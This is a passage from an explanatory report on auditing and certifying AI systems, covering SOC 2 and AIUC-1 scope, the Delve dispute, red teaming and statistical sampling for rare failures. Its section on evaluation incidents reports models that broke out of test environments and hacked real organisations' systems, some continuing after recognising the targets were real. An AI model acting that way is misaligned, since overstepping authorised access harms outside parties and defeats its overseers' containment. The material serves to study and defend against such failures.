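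AIUC writes the criteria, runs the tests, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which earned their income from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes an insured loss.

That reply has some merit, and the rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated. But it applies only to harm that leads to an insurance claim. Someone will probably file a claim if an agent leaks a customer's card number, but if it gives slightly bad advice to 50,000 people, few of them may ever find out. An insurer can also accept a risky client at a higher premium, and a buyer who sees only the certificate wouldn't know.

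In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would pair SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1. They say this provides the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The combination is sensible because an accountant can find missing test records and AIUC can find weak models. The claim that the review is comprehensive is harder to accept when the company being examined chooses so much of the scope.

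### Scope and safety claims

A company can choose a narrow scope for good reasons, such as cost or customers' interest in only one product. The data company Precisely added privacy to its SOC 2 in July (Precisely, 2026). Its earlier reports weren't defective for leaving privacy out, but a customer who knew only that Precisely "had a SOC 2" might have assumed that an auditor had looked at how it handled personal data.

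Companies have even more control over the scope of an audit when it covers AI. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which of its products count as agents and which tools and data to include. A vendor could certify an agent that reads emails and sell a version that can also send them, which could do far more damage if someone manipulated it. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditors examined.

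Desai, whose firm sells such reports, similarly argues that if an assessor tests only some of a frontier developer's safeguards and reports favourably, customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

Marketing encourages hurried readers to conclude that a certificate proves an AI agent is safe. When Sensiba announced its accreditation, one of its partners said that clients need "more than internal claims that those agents are safe", although Sensiba promised only evidence of how agents behave.

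Companies often collect several certificates. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, has a SOC 2 Type 2 report and certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. Together these give a buyer evidence about its security controls, its management of AI and its agents' resistance to attack. An accounting firm considering the software should also ask for results showing how often it misreads invoices, rather than rely on the number of certificates.

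### The Delve dispute

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. In March 2026 the security industry was debating whether hundreds of companies had received reports without that work being done. An anonymous writer called DeepDelver had accused Delve, a startup whose software helps companies prepare for security audits, of selling the appearance of compliance. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the writer alleged that audit conclusions existed before the periods they covered had ended, and that controls passed even though evidence was missing for access reviews, logging or incident response tests. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* says 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error.

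Delve denied the claims. It said that it doesn't issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It also said that the material its accuser called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance.

Templates could explain much of the similarity. SOC 2 reports contain a lot of standard wording, and young software companies that rent the same cloud services tend to have similar controls. Templates are a weaker explanation for a conclusion about June that someone wrote in May. The conclusion might have been a draft with the expected result filled in, which would be harmless only if an auditor later did the tests and changed the draft where necessary. The auditors' working papers could show whether that happened, but customers who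 receive a SOC 2 report don't see them.

Delve's statement about responsibility is correct in that only an accountant can give a SOC 2 opinion, but this doesn't make the reports reliable. If an accountant signed somebody else's conclusion without testing anything, the report would be worthless whether or not Delve had done anything wrong.

The public evidence warrants caution. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, took the allegations seriously but said he had not verified them. News accounts disagree about who Delve's customers were. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* named the AI startup Lovable among clients moving to rivals, while Infinity Compliance reported Lovable's statement that it is not a Delve customer. Both would be true if Lovable had already left. WeMoral says that the investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and that a class action followed, but neither would prove the compliance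 reports false.

Oliver complains more broadly that SOC 2 had already become a "checkbox exercise". Many buyers need a report on file before they can sign a contract, and some never read it. A supplier that knows this has little reason to pay for a thorough audit when a quick one will satisfy the same buyer. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for AIUC, warn that audits of frontier developers could also become a checkbox exercise.

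### The case for control audits

Accountants can make a good case that attestations are more repeatable than adversarial testing. Two accountants who check the same 25 model changes against the same policy should find the same exceptions, whereas two teams of experts who spend a week attacking the model might well find different weaknesses and disagree about which ones matter.

Control audits also save a great deal of effort. Without them, a developer might have to answer hundreds of slightly different security questionnaires. The Journal of Accountancy calls SOC 2 "a widely accepted reporting format", and a bank's purchasing department already knows where to find the opinion and the exceptions. Buyers can also check some certificates publicly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, now lists AIUC-1 certificates in its registry, which should make it harder for a supplier to fake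 one.

The results are less comparable than they look because each developer writes its own controls, just as the hiring-tool vendors chose their own impact ratios. A buyer can see how strict the controls are from a SOC 2 report, which describes each one, but would have to ask the company for more documents if it has only an ISO certificate.

Control audits are most useful where the danger comes from staff skipping a step that everyone agrees they should take. After the escapes from test environments at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, for example, a developer could require an engineer to confirm that the environment is cut off from the internet before any test starts. An accountant could then pick 25 test runs and find any that nobody had checked, without knowing much about how the model works.

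## Penetration testing applied to AI

Companies hire penetration testers to attack a system with its owner's permission and find weaknesses that an accountant would miss, such as a way out of a test environment that nobody had thought to check. AI developers use a similar procedure called red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

### How a penetration test works

Suppose a payroll company hires testers to find out whether an outsider could read its customers' salary records. The company and the testers first agree in writing which systems the testers may attack, on which dates, what they must not do, and whom to call if something breaks. NIST (2008) calls these constraints the rules of engagement. Without permission, the same work would usually be a crime, and the company can give permission only for systems it controls. Under NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security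 Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115), testers who receive a list of public internet addresses should therefore check that the addresses belong to the client before they start.

The testers then study the system, look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. An automated scanner can only report that a weakness may exist, whereas a tester confirms it by exploiting it. Each success may reveal something new to attack, so the testers alternate between exploring and attacking. A forgotten account and a carelessly granted permission might each look minor in a scanner's report, but together they could give the testers access to the salary records. The testers can agree to stop before they do damage, though NIST warns that careful planning never removes the risk entirely.

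In their report, the testers rate each weakness by severity and recommend fixes. The company makes the fixes, and the testers test again. They usually don't judge compliance, so a penetration test is closer to an evaluation than to an audit.

Financial regulators have stricter versions of penetration testing. The Bank of England introduced CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU in 2018. Under both, specialists first research which criminals or states are likely to attack a particular bank and how they work. Testers then imitate those attackers against the live systems behind critical services such as payments. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so it also shows whether the bank's defenders notice an attack. Supervisors follow the test and see the plan for repairs. Since January 2025, European Union law has required financial firms that regulators select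 to undergo such tests, generally every three years.

### Red teaming a model

A red team attacking the bank assistant from the earlier example would follow much the same steps. The bank and the team would agree on which version to attack, and the bank would set a goal, such as getting the assistant to reveal another customer's balance. The team would try many approaches, build on the ones that partly worked, and rank its findings. The bank would change the assistant, and the team would attack it again. Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 of the company's generative AI products by early 2025, recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair because no single round makes a system secure.

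Penetration testing for AI differs from the conventional kind mainly in who can do it. People can attack a language model in ordinary language, so a useful red team may include a chemist or a child psychologist with no experience of breaking into networks. The team still needs security experts if the model can open files or move money.

Brundage and colleagues draw several lessons from penetration testing for audits of frontier developers. Auditors should attack the safeguards against misuse instead of relying on checklists, since outside testers can find serious weaknesses that even a good in-house team has missed. Auditors can still cooperate with the developer on repairs. Developers can also pay rewards to anyone who reports a serious weakness, which brings in more testers and continues scrutiny between formal tests. The researchers think findings should eventually become public so that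 other companies can learn from them.

### What a failed attack proves

A tester who reads a company's salary records shows that someone with similar skill and access could do the same, but a failed attempt shows only that this tester didn't succeed in the time available. Brundage and colleagues make this point about state-backed attackers. A real one might succeed even if a realistic imitation fails, and better imitations cost more.

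A report of a failed attack should state who the testers were, how long they had, and what access they had. Two generalists who spend five days with the public version of a model provide much weaker evidence than ten specialists who spend two months with the developer's documents and a version without its outer filters. Both teams might truthfully report that they found no way to obtain help with a chemical weapon. Testers who find serious problems may still miss others. Brennen and Ashley wrote that three months was not enough for an exhaustive security test of FakeFinder.

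Failed attacks still provide some evidence that a system is secure. If the developer secretly planted ten weaknesses and the testers found nine, their failure to find any others would be more reassuring than if they had found only two. This check would be imperfect because the developer can only plant the kinds of weaknesses it already knows about, but it would give readers some measure of the testers' skill, which a list of their qualifications doesn't.

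### Defining and ranking a weakness

A penetration tester who can read a payroll company's salary records has clearly found a weakness, because strangers aren't supposed to see them. An AI red team often can't be so sure. If a model explains how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, the answer may help a nurse, a worried parent or someone considering suicide, so two red teamers could disagree about whether to report it.

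The bank can settle many such disputes with specific rules, like the one that sends requests for investment advice to staff. A frontier developer's published policies won't anticipate every request, so a red team that reports a surprising answer may be raising a question about what the policy should be. The report is useful, but an auditor shouldn't count the answer as a failure to meet a criterion that didn't exist at the time.

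Penetration test findings are harder to rank for AI models than for conventional software. Security teams often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates weaknesses from 0 to 10, mainly according to how easily someone can exploit them and how much they expose, corrupt or disable. These measures suit flaws in a payroll database better than flaws in a model's advice.

Suppose a red team reports two findings about a model. Any user can get it to write insults, and a chemist who spent two weeks on the problem found a prompt that produces dangerous instructions once in 500 attempts. If the chemist's prompt leaked, other people could copy it in seconds, so the second finding may be easier to exploit than it looks. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried the prompt 1,000 times would have about an 86 per cent chance of getting the instructions at least once. How much this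 matters depends on whether the instructions are correct and whether the person could have found them in a library. A security expert probably can't judge either. A red team should report the effort, the success rate and the possible harm separately, because a single score would hide why people disagree about a finding.

### Repairing and retesting a model

When programmers correct a software flaw, they can often identify the faulty code and explain why the correction removes it. Developers who retrain a model usually have no such explanation. The new version may refuse the exact prompts that the red team reported but comply when someone rephrases them.

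Testers can check for this by keeping some of their successful attacks secret. Suppose a red team finds 60 prompts that defeat a safeguard. It gives the developer 40 and withholds 20, along with a set of ordinary requests that the model should answer. These could be the results:

| Test | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the developer saw | 40 of 40 succeed | 0 of 40 succeed |
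| Attacks the team withheld | 20 of 20 succeed | 9 of 20 succeed |
| Ordinary requests | 5 of 500 refused | 60 of 500 refused |

The withheld attacks show that much of the weakness remains, and the ordinary requests show that the model now turns away 12 per cent of legitimate users, up from 1 per cent. If the team repeated only the attacks it had reported, it would miss both problems and the repair would look complete. The team would also need to write new attacks, since a determined attacker would adapt to the new version.

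Developers can fix some weaknesses more reliably outside the model. If a red team tricks a bank's AI assistant into transferring money, the bank could retrain the assistant to recognise such tricks, or it could remove the assistant's permission to make transfers. Removing the permission blocks every such trick, including ones nobody has invented yet, but customers lose the feature. An auditor should therefore ask what the developer changed, as well as whether the system passed the retest.

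### Failures without an attacker

Red teams look for what a hostile person could do, but most of the AI failures that IQT Labs and BNH.AI collected were unintentional. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay invoices. A supplier changes its name and sends the same invoice twice, and the agent pays both. A red team might never have tested for this because it doesn't involve an attack.

Aerospace and nuclear engineers look for such failures with hazard analysis. They begin with the outcomes they want to avoid and work out how the system's parts, including its staff, could produce them. For the payment agent, an engineer could ask what would happen if it paid the wrong supplier, paid twice, paid late or failed to pay. The engineer would then look for possible causes, such as a duplicate record or an approver on holiday, and identify controls. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors review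 these analyses along with the evaluation results. They also recommend learning from near misses, such as a second payment that a clerk happened to stop.

Engineers doing a hazard analysis can miss causes they haven't imagined. But for the payment agent, hazard analysis would find more of the ordinary failures than another week of attacks, so an auditor with limited time should probably start with it.

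A hazard analysis of an AI security test would have to include the consequences of the test environment being connected to the internet, as happened at several developers in 2026.

### Tests that reached real companies

In these tests, the model is the attacker. The evaluator sets up a fictional company's network and asks the model to break in and retrieve hidden information, usually with the developer's normal safeguards switched off so that the test measures what the model can do.

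According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems during tests with Irregular, an outside evaluator. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have internet access, and most of the time they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

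In July, after OpenAI disclosed an escape of its own, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had reached real organisations, the earliest in April. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic contacted had noticed.

According to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026), Meta reported in August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside company's online service during a test by Irregular. OpenAI also reported that a mistake in Irregular's test environment had let OpenAI's models reach the internet. In an earlier OpenAI incident, which affected the AI platform Hugging Face, the models broke out of an environment that was supposed to contain them. A correct setup might have prevented the cases involving Irregular, but the Hugging Face case shows that a capable model may break through the containment itself.

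Irregular acknowledged in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had unintentionally made internet access available. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts complained that Irregular left important questions unanswered, and notes that the company did not give the total number of incidents. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular attributed its customers' disclosures to one issue in one test scenario. But Anthropic described three different scenarios. Both accounts could be true if the scenarios shared a faulty setup, though a customer would reasonably want to see the records.

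### Rules of engagement for models

Human testers know the limits of their permission. They can phone the client when something looks wrong, and they risk prosecution if they carry on. Anthropic's models had instructions that set no limits on where to look for the hidden information. Anthropic thinks the models would probably not have used the internet if the instructions had explained which systems were in scope. That seems plausible, but evaluators would be unwise to rely on it.

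The models also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that they were real in four runs but did not stop in any of them. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled cases are not enough to show whether newer models are safer. A rule to stop when a target is real works only if the model can tell, and evaluators deliberately make fictional targets realistic.

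The evaluator has to enforce the limits outside the model. It can block every connection except those to the practice network, test the blocks before the model starts, and monitor the network and halt the run if necessary. The rules should list the systems the model may touch and forbid everything else, because a list of forbidden systems can leave some out. One of Anthropic's models affected 15 outside systems, including one at a security company that it had not targeted and that nobody would have thought to forbid.

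NIST's advice to check who owns a target before testing it also applies to invented companies. In one Anthropic scenario, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Semafor reported that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. This makes the tests safer but less realistic, since real attackers use the internet, and a model that fails without it might succeed with it.

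Contracts for these tests need to change too. SC Media argues that a customer should be able to ask months later whether a faulty setup affected its tests. The evaluator could answer only if it had recorded the version and settings for each run. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these include notifying the government and confirming that agents are contained before they resume work.

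### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Unlike the payroll company's testers, an independent researcher who tests a public chatbot has no contract with the developer. The developer's terms of service may forbid attempts to defeat the chatbot's safeguards, even though a researcher can't test them any other way. The developer could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. It is also unclear whether "security research" includes testing a chatbot for bias or bad medical advice.

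Brundage and colleagues argue for a safe harbour that would protect testers from some lawsuits and from losing their accounts, provided they disclose their rules of engagement, report weaknesses responsibly, and do not take or misuse sensitive information. Developers could offer much of this protection now by publishing permission to test and promising not to retaliate.

Auditors with contracts may need protection from lawsuits as well. An audit firm is usually much smaller than a frontier developer, and a developer whose share price fell after a critical report might sue. If one lawsuit could bankrupt the firm, it might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, where an independent opinion would be most useful.

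A broad safe harbour could leave injured people with nobody to hold responsible. Suppose an auditor carelessly approves an AI assistant's safeguards, a hospital relies on the report, and the assistant's advice harms a patient. The developer might argue that it relied on the auditor, and the auditor might claim protection under the safe harbour. Brundage and colleagues call this a liability gap and want any safe harbour to avoid it.

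Lawmakers could narrow the gap by protecting auditors from developers who object to honest findings, but not from people harmed by careless work. The same limit should apply to tests that spread beyond their intended targets. A developer can let someone attack its own model, but it can't waive the rights of another company whose systems the test reaches by mistake.

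## Sampling, materiality and rare failures

An auditor who has permission to test a system must still decide how many tests are enough. In the SOC 2 example, the auditor picked 25 of a developer's 120 model changes. If staff had broken the release rule only once, a random sample of 25 would miss it 79 per cent of the time. If they had broken it 12 times, the auditor would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding nothing. A sample of this size will therefore usually reveal repeated violations but miss a single one. Financial auditors mostly look for repeated errors because one small error rarely changes the accounts, but a single lapse with an AI system may be important.

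### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the chance that an auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that are materially wrong. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, defines its parts in PCAOB's *AS 1101*. Inherent risk is the chance of a material error before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the chance that those controls fail to prevent or catch the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. Auditors often multiply the three:

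audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the machine-tool maker's auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 per cent for sales. Companies often record December sales in the wrong year, so the auditor assumes the worst and sets inherent risk at 100 per cent. The auditor thinks the company's controls would catch about half of these errors, which makes control risk 50 per cent. Then 0.05 = 1 × 0.5 × detection risk, so detection risk may be at most 10 per cent. If the controls would catch none of the errors, detection risk could be at most 5 per cent, and the auditor would have to test more sales.

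The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, warns that the model is not a complete formula. The 50 per cent is a judgement, so the 10 per cent that depends on it is no more exact. An accountant can base that judgement on years of testing similar controls. An auditor testing a filter that blocks requests for weapons has much less evidence to rely on, because next year's attackers may not behave like last year's.

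The multiplication also works only if detection risk is measured on the errors that the controls have already missed. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers. The developer's monitoring software misses 50 of them, and the auditor's software, run on all 100, would miss ten. If five of those ten are among the 50 that the monitoring missed, five get past both checks, as the multiplication predicts. But if the monitoring missed all ten, the risk is twice what the auditor calculated. This could easily happen if the developer and the auditor use similar language models to judge the answers.

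### Counting clean tests

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its uses, and each test is an independent, random draw from those uses. The system passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p* needs enough tests that a system failing at that rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

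(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. As ln(0.05) is about −3, the auditor needs roughly 3/*p* tests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Daily failures at that rate, with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
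| 5% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1 |

In a PCAOB example very close to the first row, an auditor finds no failures in 60 items and concludes that the true failure rate is probably below 5 per cent. An auditor who can accept a 10 per cent risk of being wrong needs only 45 items.

The number of tests an auditor needs hardly depends on the size of the population unless the population is very small, so a system with a billion uses needs no more tests than one with a million. But at the same failure rate, the system with more uses will fail more often. With a million uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in a million means about one failure a day, or 365 a year.

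The auditor must also set the number of tests and the number of failures allowed before seeing the results. Suppose one of the 59 tests fails and the developer asks the auditor to continue. One failure in 93 tests would also rule out a 5 per cent rate, provided the auditor had planned on 93 from the start. But if the auditor stops at 59 when none fails and continues to 93 when one does, the system gets two chances to pass. A system that fails 5 per cent of the time would then pass about 7.5 per cent of the time.

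### Where the assumptions break

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and randomly sampled from real uses, that someone judges each output correctly, and that nobody is choosing inputs to cause a failure. An accountant sampling invoices can come fairly close to meeting all these assumptions unless someone is committing fraud, but an AI auditor usually can't.

An accountant can sample from a list of the year's invoices, but a new model has no past uses to sample, and researchers often write its test questions. A model could answer 30,000 clearly written exam questions safely and still give unsafe advice to a tired nurse who leaves out half the details. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect both "ecological validity", which means that test conditions resemble real use, and "construct validity", which means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A model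 that behaves differently when tested would undermine both.

An auditor can also sample real records from the wrong population. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger et al., 2025) compares samples of social media posts taken before and after a platform removes forbidden content. The first sample shows what people upload, while the second shows what other users see but omits everything the platform caught. Accountants have the same problem when they look for unrecorded sales, which they can't find by sampling recorded ones. Similarly, an auditor who samples only a monitoring system's alerts won't see the harmful conversations it missed.

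Test results are not independent when they share a cause. Suppose an auditor runs 30 prompts 100 times each and finds no failures. If the 3,000 results were independent, they would rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. If the model responds to each prompt the same way every time, the auditor has only 30 independent tests and can rule out only rates above about 10 per cent.

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary, so repetition has some value. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the majority verdict from 20 answers to the same prompt. The two agreed 92.5 per cent of the time. The paper recommends at least three answers per prompt, which may be enough to find the majority verdict but not a rare failure. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 20 attempts, three answers will all be harmless about 86 per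 cent of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates rose from near zero and settled only after a moderate number of repetitions.

AI agents make independence harder still, because their tasks have many steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines a common test for dangerous tasks such as acquiring computing resources. The evaluator divides the task into milestones and starts the agent several times just before each one. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails ten times at each. The evaluator wants 97.5 per cent confidence that the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the whole task. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, the results support that claim for up to 169 attempts, where an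 attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support it for only ten attempts.

Even those figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that limiting the average success rate isn't enough. Suppose one company network in ten has a weak password that gives access to everything, and an agent passes two milestones on those networks but neither on the others. If each test used a fresh network, the agent would pass each milestone 10 per cent of the time. Multiplying those rates gives a 1 per cent chance of passing both, but the true chance is 10 per cent.

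The third assumption, reliable judgement, is difficult to meet at this scale. Checking 3 million answers at one minute each would take one person nearly 28 years of full-time work, so auditors use software as the judge. If the software misses a fifth of failures at random, the auditor can compensate by running 25 per cent more tests. But if it always misses one kind of failure, such as a plausible but wrong dose, more tests won't help. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in 1,000 would also produce about 30 false alarms in 30,000 tests, and someone would have to check them all.

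The PCAOB calls errors of this sort nonsampling risk, because an auditor could examine every item and still reach the wrong conclusion. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from research on TikTok. The platform used the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who accepted these explanations as evidence would have been misled however many they read.

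Attackers choose inputs to make a system fail, so a random sample of last month's conversations can't replace adversarial testing. Suppose an assistant fails ordinary users once in a million uses, but one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, who succeeds once in 100 tries. With a million uses a day, attackers would cause about ten failures and everyone else about one. The auditor can't determine the share of attackers in advance, and it could jump on the day someone publishes a successful prompt.

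### Materiality and unequal harms

Even with a perfect sample, the auditor must decide how much failure is acceptable. For accounts, a common starting point for materiality is 5 per cent of pre-tax profit. If the machine-tool maker earned $10 million before tax, the threshold would be $500,000. Suppose the $3 million order cost $2 million to make. Recording it a year early would overstate profit by $1 million, so the auditor would ask for a correction. Two errors of $300,000, each below the threshold, would together exceed it if both overstated profit, but would cancel out if one understated it. The percentage is only a guide, because a smaller error may matter if it turns a loss into a profit or conceals fraud.

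Auditors have used similar percentages for very different subjects. Google (2025) published Ernst & Young's audit of Google Play under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The auditors treated an error above 5 per cent as material for obligations as different as giving authorities a contact point and explaining content moderation rules. They applied the same margin to time, so a control could be ineffective for about 18 days of the year without crossing the threshold. This seems harmless for a contact page, but a 5 per cent margin would allow an assistant with a million uses a day to give 50,000 bad answers daily.

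Ernst & Young also counted any "other material qualitative variance", so it could object to a rarer but more serious failure. The wording gives readers little idea of what would qualify. The firm stated that it gave no opinion on the design or operation of Google Play's algorithmic systems, so its report can't show whether a 5 per cent threshold would suit them.

Auditors can add up the errors in a set of accounts because every error is an amount of money. Suppose a bank's AI assistant overcharges 1,000 customers by $10 each and reveals one woman's new address to a violent former husband. The overcharges total $10,000, but any price the auditor put on the second failure would be a moral judgement that the bank's customers could reasonably reject. Harms to different people also don't cancel out, so wrongly accepting one applicant doesn't make up for wrongly refusing another.

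Averages create a similar problem. Suppose 2 per cent of the assistant's customers write in Vietnamese and get wrong answers 30 per cent of the time, while everyone else gets them 1 per cent of the time. The overall error rate is 1.58 per cent (0.98 × 1 per cent + 0.02 × 30 per cent), which is below 5 per cent. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 20 in Vietnamese, and an auditor who counted only the total number of errors would probably not notice that about six of those 20 had wrong answers.

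Real systems can be accurate overall and still be biased against one group. Brennen points out in *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* that the FakeFinder model ranked among the most accurate of more than 35,000 contest entries but was biased against East Asian faces.

### Better samples and separate limits

Auditors can find the problem in Vietnamese with stratified testing, which means dividing the uses into groups and sampling each separately. In a sample of 300 Vietnamese conversations, about 90 would be wrong, too many to overlook. Financial auditors already group similar items to reduce the number they must test. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires more of auditors of large online platforms, who must choose representative samples without interference from the platform and, where appropriate, examine concerns about minors and minorities. But the regulation sets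 no sample size, and Solarova and colleagues found that the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok differed greatly in method.

Stratified testing can protect only groups that the auditor has thought of and can identify. The number of tests also grows quickly. Ten languages and five subjects make 50 combinations, and ruling out a 1 per cent failure rate in each would take nearly 15,000 clean tests in total. Testing the rest of the 7,000 languages that concerned the RoBERTa team would take many more.

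Risk-based testing concentrates on areas where a failure would do the most damage. The PCAOB expects auditors to examine an item individually if an error in it could be material by itself. An auditor of a bank's AI assistant could likewise test every tool that lets the assistant move money, and only sample its answers about branch opening hours. Gomez and colleagues recommend that a frontier developer's internal auditors set their priorities this way instead of visiting each team in turn. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it doesn't address dangers that the auditor has underestimated. The auditor also can't estimate an overall failure rate from tests that concentrate on the worst cases. Adding a modest random sample would give the auditor some chance of finding failures they didn't expect.

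Importance sampling can estimate the overall failure rate from concentrated tests. The tester makes rare failures more common, counts them, and corrects for the increase. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses a related method for models whose safety training has made failures rare. The method measures how that training changed the model's choice of words, pushes the model in a direction that makes failures more frequent, and uses the trend to estimate the original rate. With about 1,000 labelled responses and a preliminary scan that takes little compute, it could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Direct testing can need hundreds of thousands of responses for this.

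Thirty-seven of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate they measured directly. This is impressive for so few labels, but at a million uses a day, an estimate of ten failures could mean 30 actual failures. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and repeatedly shift their tests towards half-finished answers that seem likely to end badly. Their method uses signals from inside the model, which an outside auditor may not be allowed to see.

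*SCARCE* (2026) addresses the case in which some users are attackers. It breaks a rare failure into a series of steps towards it, each about ten times less likely than the last. Estimating a rate of 1 in a million directly takes about 100 million tests by the paper's rule of thumb, while ruling that rate out takes 3 million. With six steps and, say, 1,000 tests at each, estimating it would take about 6,000 tests, but the tester needs a good measure of how close an answer is to failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) discusses some methods of this kind that overestimate rare failures and others whose estimates collapse to zero. All these methods estimate the failure rate for a chosen set of inputs, which may not resemble real use.

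Incident data come from real use. At a million uses a day, three days without a failure would be as strong statistically as 3 million clean tests, if the developer noticed every failure. If customers reported only one failure in ten, three days without a report would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 100,000, or ten failures a day. Brundage and colleagues recommend a new review after any serious incident, which would help an auditor correct a mistaken view of the risks. If the failure is helping someone make a biological weapon, though, the first incident could be the catastrophe the audit was supposed to prevent.

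Separate thresholds can solve the problem of adding unlike harms together, which remains even with better samples. Under the European Commission's regulation, auditors set a materiality threshold for each obligation, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the obligations negative. A platform therefore can't offset a failure to protect children by labelling its advertisements well. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) similarly calls for auditors to quantify the uncertainty attached to each criterion. The bank could allow one wrong fee in 1,000 answers, apply that limit to each language group, and set a far lower limit for revealing a customer's address.

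Someone still has to choose those limits, and the customers who bear the harm may not get a say. Some limits will be too low for any practical number of tests to confirm. If the bank decides that its assistant must never reveal another customer's address, even 3 million test conversations without a disclosure would be consistent with almost one disclosure a day. The auditor would do better to check whether the assistant can open other customers' records at all.

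## Assurance when systems change or deceive

If an auditor confirms that a bank's AI assistant can't open other customers' records, the finding holds only until someone changes the assistant's permissions, which an engineer could do the next morning. Financial auditors mostly avoid this problem because their opinion covers a fixed period. If a manufacturer's factory burns down in June, the opinion on last year's accounts is still correct. A SOC 2 Type 2 report also covers a past period. But people who read an AI audit usually want to know how the system will behave next month, when it may have changed.

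### Findings that expire

A model's weights can stay the same while its instructions, filters or tools change, which Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. They therefore want each certification to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. When one of these changes, the certification should be downgraded or flagged until an auditor reviews it.

Suppose an auditor examined the bank's assistant in March and reported three findings:

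| Finding in March | What it depends on | A change that would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't reveal another customer's address | It can open only the signed-in customer's records | The bank connects a tool that searches all customers' letters |
| It quotes a wrong fee in fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 | The model, its instructions and the price list | The supplier replaces the model |
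| Staff review every complaint within two days | The complaints team's procedure and workload | The bank hands the work to a contractor |

In April the bank connects the search tool so that customers can ask about old correspondence. The model hasn't changed, and the assistant may quote fees as accurately as before. But the first finding is void because the auditor's reason for believing it no longer applies. The auditor would have to check whether the tool limits its results to the customer who is asking. Because the March report gave the conditions for its findings, a reader in May can tell which ones to stop relying on.

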